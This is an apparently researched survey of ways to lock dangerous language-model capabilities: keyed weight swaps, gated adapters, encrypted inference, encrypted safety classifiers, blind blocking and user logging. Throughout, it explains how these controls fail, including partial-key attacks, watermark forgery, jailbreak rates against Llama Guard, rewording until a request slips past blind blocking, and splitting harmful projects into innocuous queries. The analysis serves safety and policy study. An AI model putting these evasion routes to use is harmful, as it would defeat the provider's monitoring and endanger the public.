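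The key is a list of swaps involving about 5% of the model's weights. One entry might swap a particular neuron in layer 3 with a particular neuron in layer 9, and others swap attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate words to one another. Everyone downloads the same weights, which work as an ordinary model in their published order. An authorised user who makes the swaps before running the model gets an extra ability.

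Swapping parts of a finished model would wreck it, so El Feghali and colleagues train both arrangements from the start. In the first stage, both learn from ordinary English web pages. The swappable weights learn only from the mistakes of the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% learn from both. The public arrangement cannot adjust the swappable weights to suit itself, so it comes to depend on them less. In the second stage, the other 95% are frozen and the swappable weights learn the private material in their keyed order, with a penalty for disturbing the public model:

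training loss = error on private data with the key + β × change in the public model's predictions

β sets the size of the penalty for a change in public behaviour. El Feghali and colleagues could not test dangerous abilities in such small models, so they used three harmless substitutes.

| Private material | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish text | 650 million | Steady improvement in predicting Spanish | No improvement |
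| Following instructions | 650 million | Win rate above 85% | Win rate about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | All 400 recalled | None recalled |

Training the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step adds only about 5% to the computation, and the public model needs only about 6% more steps to match an ordinary one. El Feghali and colleagues also built a version with three keys. The first key adds German, the second adds German and Turkish, and the third adds German, Turkish and Spanish.

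They attacked the lock in three ways, always using the biographies. First they fine-tuned the public arrangement on half the biographies and tested it on the other half. It recalled none of those, even after 100 passes through the data, the same result as a model that had never seen any of the biographies. Then they applied random parts of the key, and recall stayed near zero until they had applied more than 90% of it. Finally they tried to identify the swappable weights by size, which partly worked but did not reveal which weights to swap with each other.

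These results are encouraging, but invented biographies are an easy case for the defender because you can't infer one made-up person's salary from another's, while someone who has learned half of a virology course can work out a good deal of the rest. El Feghali and colleagues have no proof that the lock is secure, and they say an attacker with a lot of computing power might search for the swaps more systematically.

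### Adapters that need a key

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, trained one on two versions of each example, so that the model learned to give the proper answer when the prompt began with a key and to output a marker meaning "blocked" when there was no key. Software just before the model's final step also scrambles the model's internal numbers unless the request has the right key.

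Khan's tests used about twenty items per task. With the key, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 67% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94% for the original model, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 40%, compared with 35%. Without the key, both scored zero, as expected, since in normal service the system returns the blocked marker without running the model. General, coding and mathematics requests had separate keys. The right key worked for 91 to 96% of prompts and a wrong one for at most 10%. The scrambling slowed the models by about 40%.

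In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train two adapters on the same documents, one with the personal details included and one with them removed. The key is a special token at the start of the prompt, and a small router reads it to choose between the adapters. Later tokens don't affect how these models process earlier ones, so nothing a user writes after the key can change the router's choice. In tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the router always chose correctly. With the key, the model predicted text about as well as one trained on the unaltered documents, and without it the model leaked far less personal information.

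Both designs need a server that the user does not control. Anyone with Khan's files could delete the scrambling software, and anyone with Shaaban and Elmahallawy's could load the revealing adapter directly. So a provider can use either design to serve several kinds of customer with one model, but neither keeps a capability locked on the customer's own machine.

### Why security composes and utility does not

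The same is true of Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, who use no secret key at all. Their provider weakens the model by a different amount for each customer, and customers can only send it questions. They build on Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, who replace large tables of weights in the model with products of two thinner tables:

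W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here each B is a column and each A is a row. The provider chooses g, the number of terms to keep. With a smaller g, the model can perform fewer computations. Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the model with g at its maximum and at random lower values, so that performance declines gradually as g falls instead of collapsing.

Vanagas and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model 84 such dials with ten positions each. They searched for positions that would worsen its answers on one dangerous subject without worsening its answers on other subjects, then tested them on multiple-choice questions they had not used in the search. Guessing would score 25%.

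| Questions | No restriction | Restriction for that subject | All three restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.1% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 41.6% | 42.6% | 41.3% |

The restrictions barely work. A customer barred from dangerous biology would still get 61% of the questions right, and the cybersecurity restriction had no useful effect. The chemistry restriction had seemed three times as strong on the questions used for the search. Vanagas and colleagues report this difference prominently.

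The title refers to applying two restrictions to one customer, which the provider does by setting each dial to the lower of the positions the two restrictions call for. "Security composes" means that a customer barred from biology does not regain it when the provider also bars chemistry. This would be mathematically guaranteed if turning a dial down never improved an answer. It sometimes does, but on the fresh questions no combination of restrictions gave back more than 2.4 percentage points.

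Two restrictions can each be harmless to a model's utility but seriously damage it together. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer to a history question is 1.0, and each restriction lowers that margin by 0.6. With either restriction alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model still answers correctly. With both, it is −0.2 and the model gets the question wrong. In a second model, SmolLM2, no single restriction changed the score on history, law, philosophy and economics by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A provider therefore has to test every combination it sells.

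Security that holds against each customer separately also fails when customers cooperate. If one is barred from biology and another from chemistry, each can ask the other's forbidden questions, so together they can get answers in both subjects.

### A copied key

Of these designs, only Tiered Language Models keep a capability locked when the user has the weights, and that protection ends once someone unlocks it. An authorised user who makes the swaps has an ordinary set of weights that includes the restricted capability. They can save the file, run it offline indefinitely, and share it. The provider cannot count or log their calls, and it cannot revoke a key after someone has used it.

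Every authorised user of a tier would also hold the same list of swaps, so a leaked list would not reveal who leaked it. El Feghali and colleagues put the list at 13 kilobytes for their larger model and estimate 539 kilobytes for a model with 200 billion parameters, compared with 3.7 gigabytes for an adapter with similar abilities. They count the small size as an advantage because it makes the list easy to send to customers, but it also makes the list easier to leak.

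The other designers mostly do not solve this problem themselves. Shaaban and Elmahallawy say that a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. They also say that misuse by an authorised insider looks the same as legitimate use and is out of scope. Khan suggests rate limits, watermarks and usage policies against customers who use a valid key to collect answers for training their own model.

Fingerprints are a partial remedy. Before handing over a model, the owner trains it to give odd answers to certain secret questions, and later puts those questions to any service it suspects of running a copy. Cheng reports fitting 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no measurable loss of quality. The owner can use them to catch a company that sells access to a copied model, but can't use them to detect private use of a copy or to take the model back.

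### Asking permission for every use

Alternatively, the provider can keep the key and make the user come back for each query. Cheng proposes splitting the model so that users download most of it and the owner keeps a small piece, which Cheng calls the "critical compute". For each input x, the owner uses its piece to produce a permission s(x). The downloaded part should give a good answer only when it receives both x and s(x).

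The model could be published with a program that checks each input for the owner's digital signature, but the user can delete the check. Cheng considers entangling the check with the model so that it is hard to find, which makes it harder to remove but does not guarantee security. The model could also run inside a hardware enclave on the user's machine, but then everyone has to trust the chip's maker.

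As a third option, the owner could publish the weights under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The user runs the encrypted model and gets an encrypted answer, which only the owner can decrypt. Cheng estimates that this makes the model about a thousand times slower.

That version also has a privacy problem, because the owner can read the answer after decrypting it. The user could hide the answer by adding a random number before sending it and subtracting the number afterwards, but the user could extract the model's weights the same way. If an encrypted weight is 5 and the user adds 8, the owner decrypts 13 and sends it back, and the user subtracts 8 to get the weight. The owner can't tell whether the number hides an answer or a weight. Preventing this would require the user to prove that the number came from an honest run of the model, which would add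 a lot more computation.

Even a perfect lock would not stop someone with unlimited authorised queries from rebuilding what the model does from its answers alone, according to a theoretical result in Cheng's slides. The owner therefore has to limit the number of queries. The safe limit depends on how complex the model is and how good a copy the attacker needs. Cheng concludes that the scheme must rely partly on making honest use cost less than theft. The practical version, OML 1.0, drops the requirement for permission in advance and uses fingerprints instead.

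### Releasing one item at a time

Opal, Kaminow's design for limiting hidden requests, gives out keys to stored files without revealing to the server which file the user wants. Kaminow was concerned with a different danger, stolen passwords. A doctor who sees three patients a day could limit her own account to three patients' records a day, so that a thief with her password could not take every record.

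The user has to get a key from the server twice, once to encrypt a file and again to read it, and only the second request should count towards her limit. Kaminow makes the two requests look identical. Each contains the blinded input, the record of past use, the proof and a new random number. When she encrypts a file, the random number becomes part of the input, and the proof shows that her counters have not changed. When she reads one, the random number is a decoy, and the proof shows that the right counter has gone up by one and is still within the limit. The server can check the proof without learning which kind of request it was.

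Kaminow describes a second version, for social media, that is closer to what an AI provider would need. Alice encrypts her posts and stores them on a server. Her friend Bob proves that he is within the limit she set, gets the key to one post through an OPRF, and then fetches the encrypted post by private information retrieval, which lets him download an item from a server without revealing which one. If Alice were a provider with a library of restricted biological data and Bob were the virology laboratory, the provider could limit how many records the laboratory opened without seeing which ones.

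### A key that never comes together

Once Bob has a key, he can keep it. *Tandem* (Lueks, Hampiholi and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that if a system rebuilds a key on the user's device, anyone who breaks into the device can copy the key and use it indefinitely. The paper proposes splitting the key between the device and a server, which together sign a message or prove the user's identity without either ever holding the whole key. The server can limit how often the key is used and can stop taking part if the user reports a stolen phone.

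This causes a conflict between rate limits and privacy. The server has to know who is calling to find the right half of the key, so it learns when each person uses their key. Suppose Alice shows an anonymous credential to a website at 9:14, and only she and one other person contacted the key server then. If the website and the server combine their logs, they can narrow the visitor down to two people, no matter how well the messages are encrypted.

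Tandem avoids this with tokens that users collect in advance. Suppose numbers wrap around at 11 and Alice's key is 7, split into a share of 4 on her phone and a share of 3 on the server. In the morning she logs in and picks a random number, say 5. She adds it to an encrypted copy of the server's share, which she cannot read, and the server signs the result without seeing it. In the afternoon she connects anonymously and hands over the signed result as her token. The server checks its signature and decrypts the share, which is now 3 + 5 = 8. Alice subtracts 5 from her own share and gets −1, which wraps around to 10. The shares still add up to the key, because 8 + 10 = 18 wraps around to 7, but the server has never seen the 8 in connection with Alice.

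The server limits how many tokens Alice can collect, and so how many she can use. If she reports her phone stolen, the server adds her to a blocked list. Anyone using a token must prove that its owner is not on the list, so the thief can't use her tokens. In a prototype, these checks and limits added 50 to 100 milliseconds on the server and 5 to 25 on the user's device. The method works only with cryptographic schemes whose keys can be split and re-randomised by simple addition.

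An AI provider could use the same method to meter a key anonymously. But a thief who gets Alice's phone needs the server for every new signature, while a customer needs it only once to decrypt a virology module. The customer then has the decrypted module, even though splitting the key kept the key itself safe.

### What a pseudorandom value can do

An OPRF returns a string of bits that can unlock something the provider prepared earlier, but that string can't provide an explanation of, for example, why a group of mutations weakens a vaccine. This is the main limit on using an OPRF to gate an AI model. The reasoning has to happen somewhere else, either on the user's computer after unlocking or on the provider's.

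Watermark detection avoids this limit because it needs only pseudorandom values. In VOW, Luan and colleagues' system, the provider's key assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible sequence of three words. If the number is below one half, the third word counts as green in that position. The watermarked model favours green words, so a text with far more than half of its words green probably came from it. The provider has to perform one evaluation to determine each word's colour, so nobody can run the detector without the provider, even with all the software. For a 500-token text, the calculations took 62 milliseconds and the messages were about 13.5 times the size of the text.

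In this case the provider's secret is part of the capability, and one call gives a user nothing useful to copy. But forgery takes few queries and is hard to spot. A forger lets another model suggest two candidates for each token, asks for the colour of the first, and switches to the second if the first is red. This takes about 1.5 evaluations per token, or roughly 450 for a text of 300 tokens, and all 1,000 of the texts that Luan and colleagues made this way passed the detector. Operators of older detectors could look for a run of nearly identical queries. VOW's operator can't because the queries are blinded, although it might notice that an honest check arrives as one large batch and a forgery as hundreds of small requests.

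A provider could also use an OPRF with answers computed in advance, encrypting each one separately and letting the laboratory open the ones it wants. A protein with 1,000 positions, each of which can change in 19 ways, has 19,000 possible single mutations, and the provider could run its model on all of them. But there are about 180 million pairs of mutations and more than a trillion triples, so a laboratory interested in a group of mutations would soon need an answer the provider had not computed. Questions in ordinary language cannot be listed in advance.

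### How much one call unlocks

An unlocked item stays unlocked, so the strength of a quota depends on how much each call unlocks. If a provider allows 1,000 calls a day, someone trying to copy everything would need much longer if each call unlocked one item than if it unlocked many.

| What the provider locks | Calls needed to copy all of it | Time at 1,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter or one list of swaps | 1 | One call |
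| Four subject modules, as in Roland and colleagues' model | 4 | Four calls |
| A million separate records | 1,000,000 | 1,000 days |
| Every colour in VOW, with about 152,000 possible tokens | About 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | About ten billion years |

Fine-grained locks protect the provider's investment better than they protect the public. Copying all million records would take years with one account, or 100 days with ten, but someone who wants only the most dangerous record, and knows which one it is, can get it with one call.

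Cutting a module into pieces would not help much. If the provider split the virology module into 1,000 parts with a key for each, the laboratory would need all 1,000 keys for its first question, because the module has a part in every layer and the model uses every layer for each word. The laboratory would then have the complete module. Modules on narrower subjects would help more. When Roland and colleagues went from 4 topics to 20 in an experiment with children's stories, the topics stayed separate, though the removed ones leaked a little more. The several hundred modules imagined for the virology laboratory, one for each family of viruses, would be far more than 20, and related viruses have much more in common than story topics such as aliens and deadlines.

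### What exists and what would have to be put together

Researchers have built and tested prototypes of Tiered Language Models, both kinds of keyed adapter, model fingerprints, Tandem and VOW, and a student-sized demonstration of Opal. None of these combines an OPRF with a dangerous capability in a language model.

The simplest combination would use Roland and colleagues' training method, ordinary file encryption and a standard OPRF, all of which already exist. The provider would publish the main model openly and each sensitive module in encrypted form, and a vetted customer would make one blinded call to get the key. El Feghali and colleagues object to separate modules because withholding some of the weights defeats the purpose of open release and because large adapters are hard to distribute securely. Encryption addresses much of this objection, since everybody can download the encrypted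 module and the provider has to guard only a short key. Encryption is also probably more secure than a list of swaps, because cryptographers have studied it for decades and the swaps are new, although both modules and swaps are equally easy to copy once unlocked.

A library of locked records under Opal's limits would also need no new mathematics. In Kaminow's file version, the user's own secret goes into every key, so the provider would have to replace it with something all its customers can share, much as Alice gives all her friends one key. This could be a good product for data that people look up, such as measurements of known mutations, but it would not give them a model to reason with.

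To have both reasoning and a fresh check on every question, the provider would have to keep the virology module and let the laboratory run the rest of the model. The module has a part in every layer, so the two computers would exchange numbers at every layer for each word the model writes. Those numbers are derived from the laboratory's prompt, and a provider that received them unencrypted could work out much of what the prompt was about. The laboratory would therefore have to encrypt them, and the provider would have to run its module on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

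## The case for running the model on encrypted requests

If a provider has to run a virology module on encrypted numbers, it may as well use private inference for the whole model and release no weights. Only the laboratory can then read the answer. The provider's secret is the model itself, and customers have nothing to copy because every answer requires a new calculation on the provider's machines.

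*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists four ways to use a language model without showing the provider the prompt. Users can run the model on their own computers, but only if the provider gives them the weights. The provider can run it in an enclave, if users trust the chip. The other two are homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation, which rely mainly on mathematics.

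### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption, which Cheng considered for hiding a model's weights, can hide the prompt instead. In a toy version, the laboratory's secret key is 1,009. The laboratory encrypts a digit by adding a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,009. So 3 might become 3 + 20 + 4,036 = 4,059, and 2 might become 2 + 10 + 7,063 = 7,075. The provider multiplies these and gets 28,717,425. The laboratory divides that by 1,009, which leaves a remainder of 276, and keeps the last digit, 6, which is 3 × 2. Addition works too, since dividing 4,059 + 7,075 by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 35, which ends in 5.

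The random multiples of 10 are called noise, and they grow with each multiplication. If the provider multiplies its result by 7,075 again, the remainder should be 276 × 12 = 3,312. That is more than 1,009, so it wraps round to 285, and the laboratory reads 5 instead of 2, the last digit of the right answer, 12. Real schemes are much more elaborate, but they also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row. After that, the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, a slow procedure called bootstrapping. A scheme that can continue like this indefinitely is called fully homomorphic.

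Most systems that run language models on encrypted requests use CKKS, a scheme that works with approximate decimals and packs thousands of them into one encrypted block. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses it to generate text with the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B. Its settings allow 13 multiplications in a row, and bootstrapping takes more than half of the running time on a GPU.

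The server can only add, multiply and shift numbers around, so it has to build everything else from those operations, as Lim and colleagues describe. To approximate e to the power x, the server can compute 1 + x/128 and square it seven times. For x = 1 this gives 2.708, while the true value is 2.718. To divide by a, it starts with a guess g at 1/a and repeatedly replaces it with g(2 − ag). If a is 4, a guess of 0.2 becomes 0.24 and then 0.2496.

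These approximations need not make the model much worse. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) switches to a second encryption scheme, based on lookup tables, for steps that CKKS handles slowly, such as division. In tests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, its approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.4% on average.

### Splitting the request between two servers

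Secure multiparty computation splits the work between two or more servers, none of which sees the request. Suppose numbers wrap round at 11 and the laboratory wants to hide a 5. It sends 9 to one server and 7 to the other, because 9 + 7 = 16, which counts as 5. Neither server can learn anything about the 5 from its number alone. To double the hidden number, each server doubles its own share, giving 7 and 3, which add up to 10.

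The servers can add hidden numbers and multiply them by known weights without communicating. They have to work together on steps that depend on the hidden value, such as checking whether it is positive. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which the servers add a random mask to the hidden number and reveal only the sum. Each server then uses a key made in advance to compute its share of the result from this sum. The servers must never reuse a mask, because subtracting two sums with the same mask would reveal the difference between the hidden numbers. Each run therefore uses up a large stock of keys.

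All of this fails if the two servers combine their shares, so the provider can't run both and needs an independent company to run one of them. That is a problem for a provider whose secret is the model, because Ma and colleagues assume by default that the weights are public. Their method also works if the provider splits the weights into shares, but multiplying two hidden numbers takes more communication than multiplying a hidden number by a known one.

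Cachemir favors homomorphic encryption for similar reasons. The user sends one encrypted request and receives one encrypted answer, and the provider needs no partner. Multiparty systems require either a partner that won't collude or the user's own machine to take part, and both arrangements generate a lot of traffic. BOLT, an older two-party system, exchanged 58 gigabytes and took about five minutes when Ma and colleagues tried it on the small language model BERT.

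### Speed, traffic and size

Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster. *EncryptedLLM* (de Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) ran an encrypted pass of GPT-2 on a GPU more than 200 times faster than on a CPU. THOR, also from 2025, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a model that processes text but doesn't generate it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiled THOR's program more efficiently and cut this to 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, and to 4.9 seconds on eight of the newer H100s.

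| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE (homomorphic) | Read a 128-token prompt, Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE (homomorphic) | The same | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Cachemir (homomorphic) | Write one token, Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 1.6 min |
| ROSETTA (homomorphic) | Write one token, Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 5.2 min |
| ROSETTA (homomorphic) | Write one token, GPT-2 | One A100 | 1.3 min |
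| FuseFSS (two servers) | One pass over 64 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B | One GPU per server | 10.6 s |
| FuseFSS (two servers) | One pass over 128 tokens, GPT-2 | One GPU per server | 1.1 s |

The reported times for generating a token are uncertain. ROSETTA rebuilt Cachemir in its own framework and measured 8.2 minutes per token on the same type of GPU, five times what Cachemir reported.

Llama-3-8B takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an A100 can read about 2 terabytes of memory a second, so ordinary inference takes about 8 milliseconds per token. By this rough estimate, Cachemir is about 12,000 times slower and ROSETTA about 40,000 times slower. An answer of 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, would take less than two seconds with ordinary inference, more than five hours with Cachemir and about 17 hours with ROSETTA.

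FuseFSS is only about 1,000 times slower than ordinary inference, but it moves and stores far more data. For one pass of GPT-2, each of the two servers sends 0.78 gigabytes, and together they use up 12 gigabytes of keys. The pass through Llama-3.1-8B uses up 160 gigabytes. The times in the table also leave out most of the delay a real network would add. Ma and colleagues estimate that the 1.1 seconds for BERT-Base would become 3.4 over a fast local network and 9.9 over a long-distance one.

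An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 probably can't answer an important question well, even though the laboratory might be happy to wait overnight for a good answer. The models that providers restrict are usually much larger, and in Cachemir even the weights of Llama-3-8B take up hundreds of gigabytes once the server has prepared them for encrypted arithmetic. Lim and colleagues describe existing homomorphic systems as "far from practical deployment", and TurboFHE's improvements do not yet change that for models that write text.

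### What the provider gives up

Even if private inference became efficient, it would protect the privacy of everyone who used it, including someone trying to make a pathogen. Ma and colleagues write in FuseFSS's impact statement that more efficient private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention that rely on visibility into user queries". They suggest that a service could partly compensate with authenticated access, rate limits, and audits of outputs when someone deliberately reveals them.

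Authenticated access and rate limits work as well here as with an OPRF, but a vetted customer can still ask one catastrophic question. Auditing the outputs could detect that question only if someone other than the user sees the answer. A hospital, for example, could decrypt all its answers in one office and check them before passing them to its staff. This would help the hospital control its staff, but it wouldn't help the AI provider control the hospital, because the provider can't audit answers that only the customer can decrypt.

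### A safety classifier under encryption

A server that can run a language model on an encrypted prompt can also run a safety classifier on it. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with three classifiers. The most effective was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The server subtracts the model's "unsafe" score from its "safe" score, then applies a polynomial that maps positive differences very close to 1 and negative ones very close to 0.

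Encryption barely changed the classifiers' decisions, which matched those of the unencrypted versions 99.7% of the time. It also didn't delay the answer, because the classifier ran on a second GPU and finished while the main model was still writing. The second GPU needed about 140 gigabytes of extra memory. Alternatively, both models could share the same encrypted blocks, but this halved the number of requests the server could process at once.

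The classifiers themselves were the weak point. Min and colleagues tried 2,215 jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations designed to get round a model's safety training. Averaged over six types of attack, the main model gave a harmful answer 11.0% of the time without a classifier and 7.1% with Llama Guard. The other two classifiers made almost no difference. Llama Guard reduced harmful answers from 13% to 2% on prompts with automatically generated gibberish attached, but only from 16.3% to 16.2% on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It also blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts.

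Min and colleagues point out that multi-turn attacks are worse under encryption, because an ordinary provider can at least have a person read the conversation afterwards. They also left out classifiers that check the model's answer, because these can start only once the answer is finished and would add to the delay. Leaving them out is a serious gap for dual-use questions. A vaccine developer and someone trying to evade the vaccine can ask the same question about why some mutations weaken it, and sometimes only the answer shows how much help the model has given.

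Some encrypted checks need much less computation, but they rely on the user being honest. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, built one for AI agents that send emails or change files on someone's behalf. The user's own software turns each proposed action and its context into a list of numbers, typically 256, and encrypts the list. An outside auditor compares it with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and sends back encrypted similarity scores. The user's software decrypts the scores and decides whether to go ahead, and the auditor never learns the verdict. Scoring takes 0.176 seconds.

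This suits a company that wants to stop its agent from leaking a price list, but someone planning to misuse a model could ignore the verdict or encrypt a list of numbers that describes something else. They could also steal the auditor's examples. Luo and colleagues note that whoever decrypts the scores can work out the examples by sending suitable test lists. For instance, sending a 1 followed by zeros returns the first number of every example.

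### Blocking without a log

In HE-Guardrail the server computes the flag but can't read it, because only the user has the key. It can still act on it. Let b be 1 if the classifier flags the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the model's answer. The server computes

(1 − b) × y

under encryption and sends back the result. If b is 0, the user decrypts the answer. If b is 1, the user decrypts zero. The server performs exactly the same operations in both cases, so it blocks the request without knowing that it has done so. Min and colleagues add b × r, where r is a standard refusal, so that a blocked user gets a polite sentence instead of nothing.

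The polynomial never gives exactly 0 or 1, and a small error can reveal the answer. Min and colleagues give an example with a four-token vocabulary. The model's next token is the first, written (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal's next token is the fourth, (0, 0, 0, 1). If 1 − b comes out as 0.01 instead of 0, the user decrypts (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99), and the 0.01 shows which token the server meant to hide. So the server adds random noise whenever it blocks, which might change the result to (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The fourth number is still the largest, so the user sees the refusal, but the hidden token no longer stands out.

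The noise does not protect the answer forever, because the server draws new noise for each request while the 0.01 stays in the same place. A user who sent the same blocked request a few thousand times could average the noise away. The error should usually be much smaller than 0.01, and the number of repeats grows with the square of the reduction in error. A quota would prevent this without the provider knowing what it had prevented.

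With blind blocking, the provider's log has the same entry for a blocked request as for an answered one, so the provider can't warn the user, suspend the account or tell the police. The user can tell a refusal from an answer, so someone with a forbidden question can reword it until a version gets through. If each rewording has a 5% chance of passing and the quota is 20 requests a day, they have a 64% chance of success on the first day. With an ordinary service, nineteen refusals in a row might well draw attention to the account.

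A provider could also count flags under encryption. It would keep an encrypted total for each account, add b after every request, and multiply all later answers by a second number that becomes 0 once the total reaches 3. The account would stop working after three flagged requests, as long as the user couldn't reset the total by switching to a new encryption key. The provider would not know that it had locked anyone out unless the user complained. Counting flags would limit rewording much more tightly than an ordinary quota, but it would also lock out an innocent virologist whose work the classifier often wrongly flags.

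### Revealing one bit

Alternatively, the provider could learn b and nothing else. Two servers can do this easily by combining their shares of b and keeping their other shares separate. With homomorphic encryption, only the user can decrypt b, and a user with something to hide would report 0.

The provider can get around this by requiring proof that the prompt passed before it releases the encrypted answer. It picks a random number, say 8,231, and sends the user an encryption of (1 − b) × 8,231, with noise to hide any small error in b. A user whose prompt passed decrypts 8,231 and sends it back, and the provider releases the answer. A user whose prompt was unsafe decrypts zero, can't guess the number, and gets nothing. The provider therefore learns whether the prompt passed, though a user who loses their connection halfway looks the same as one whose prompt the classifier flagged.

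A provider that learns one bit per request can suspend an account after repeated flags, but a single flag is weak evidence of misuse. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 requests are attempts at serious misuse. A classifier that performed as Llama Guard did in Min and colleagues' tests would flag about 6 of those and about 1,830 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 300 would be correct. An ordinary provider could have a reviewer or a better model read all the flagged prompts. If requests are encrypted, the provider could still run a better classifier on them, but nobody could check its results.

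A provider that can choose the question could also use the bit to learn other details of the prompt. Instead of "is this prompt dangerous?", it could ask "does this prompt mention a mutation in the first half of the protein?" The provider keeps the encrypted prompt, so it could repeat the question, halving the range each time. Fifteen answers would be enough to identify one of the 19,000 possible single mutations in a protein with 1,000 positions. Users would therefore need assurance that the provider runs only one agreed classifier, once per request. With two servers, the independent operator could enforce this by refusing to reveal anything else. With one server, the user's software could refuse to decrypt a second bit for the same prompt, and the provider would have to prove which classifier produced the first.

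### Making the user prove that the prompt passed

The provider could also have the laboratory run a fixed classifier on its own prompt. The laboratory would then send its encrypted request with a zero-knowledge proof that the classifier's result was "safe". The provider would check the proof and refuse any request without a valid one. It would learn only that the prompt had passed, which is true of every prompt it processes.

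The proof is worthless unless it is tied to the right things:

- **The classifier's weights.** The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint of the file, and the proof must show that the user ran those weights and not a version that approves everything.
- **The encrypted request.** The proof must show that the prompt the classifier read is the prompt inside the ciphertext. Otherwise a user could prove that a soup recipe is safe and send a question about anthrax.
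- **Real text.** A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a dishonest user could encrypt numbers that match no token. The proof has to rule this out, because the classifier may never have learned to judge such inputs.
- **The conversation so far.** If the proof covers only the latest message, a user can spread a dangerous request over several harmless-looking ones.

The encrypted classifier has some of the same problems. Min and colleagues assume that users may write any prompt but otherwise follow the protocol. A user who broke the protocol might send one text to the classifier and another to the main model, unless the server itself copied the encrypted prompt to the classifier.

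*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) shows how to tie a proof to a particular model and input. Each layer of the model gets its own proof, with one commitment to the layer's input and another to its output. The verifier checks that each layer's output matches the next layer's input, and that every layer's weights match the published fingerprint. For a 12-layer model, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes. Using this for prompts would still require linking the first commitment to the encrypted request, which means proving that the encryption was done correctly.

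The proof would take a long time to generate. On an ordinary processor, Wang measured 94 seconds for one layer of a model with a width of only 128. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, Wang projects about 14 minutes on one GPU or 2 minutes on twelve. Llama Guard has about 65 times as many parameters, so if proving time grows in proportion, its proof would take about 15 hours on one GPU. That is no longer than ROSETTA's 17 hours for a 200-token answer, but the user would have to supply the GPU. A much smaller classifier would make the proof practical but would probably be easier to fool.

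Most research on zero-knowledge proofs for language models, including NanoZK, is about the provider's honesty, not the user's. A customer who pays for an expensive model wants to know that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. In NanoZK, the provider makes the proof, hides its weights from the customer, and reads the prompt as usual. To prove that a prompt is safe without revealing it, the user would have to make the proof instead. The existing work could still be useful for one-bit disclosure, where the provider has to show that it ran the agreed classifier. However, the proofs would have to cover a calculation on encrypted numbers, which is much larger than the ordinary one.

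Even with faster proofs, users would still need a copy of the classifier to run it themselves. An attacker with the weights can test as many rewordings as they like at home, without using up a quota or being refused, and can search automatically for wording that the classifier approves. With blind blocking, the attacker has to send the provider a request for each attempt. A provider that wants to keep its classifier secret therefore has to run it on its own servers, on prompts it can't read.

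## The case for knowing the user and keeping the content

Most providers can read their users' prompts, so they don't need an encrypted classifier to judge them. Supporters of identity checks and stored logs want providers to make full use of that access. A provider would find out who each customer is, read their prompts, and keep them long enough to compare with later ones. The virology laboratory would sign in under its own name, prove that it is a real laboratory, and send its mutations as unencrypted text, which the provider would store for a month.

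That is a lot to ask of the laboratory, but checking one request at a time doesn't reveal why somebody wants the answer or what else they have asked.

### Questions that are harmless one at a time

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine developers need to know this, but someone who wants to evade a vaccine might too, so even a perfect reader could not tell from the question alone whether to answer it. Users can explain their purpose in the prompt, but anyone can invent an explanation.

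The same ambiguity lets people split a dangerous project into ordinary questions that a provider would probably answer. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Staff who defend networks ask all of these questions too.

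A provider can learn more about a user's intent by considering their requests together. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and such a person is twice as likely as anyone else to send each of twenty particular requests. After one of these requests, the chance that the sender is an attacker rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50,000, which is still too low to justify acting. A provider that judges each request separately and then deletes it never gets past that figure. If the provider instead keeps the requests and knows they came from the same person, the odds double with each one, so the chance is about 1 in 100 after ten requests and about 91% after twenty.

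The 91% is too optimistic because it assumes that an innocent person who sends one of the requests is no more likely to send the others. A vaccine developer might well send all twenty, since they are all part of her job. A list of suspects based only on the log would therefore include many vaccine developers, and the provider would often need their verified identities to rule them out.

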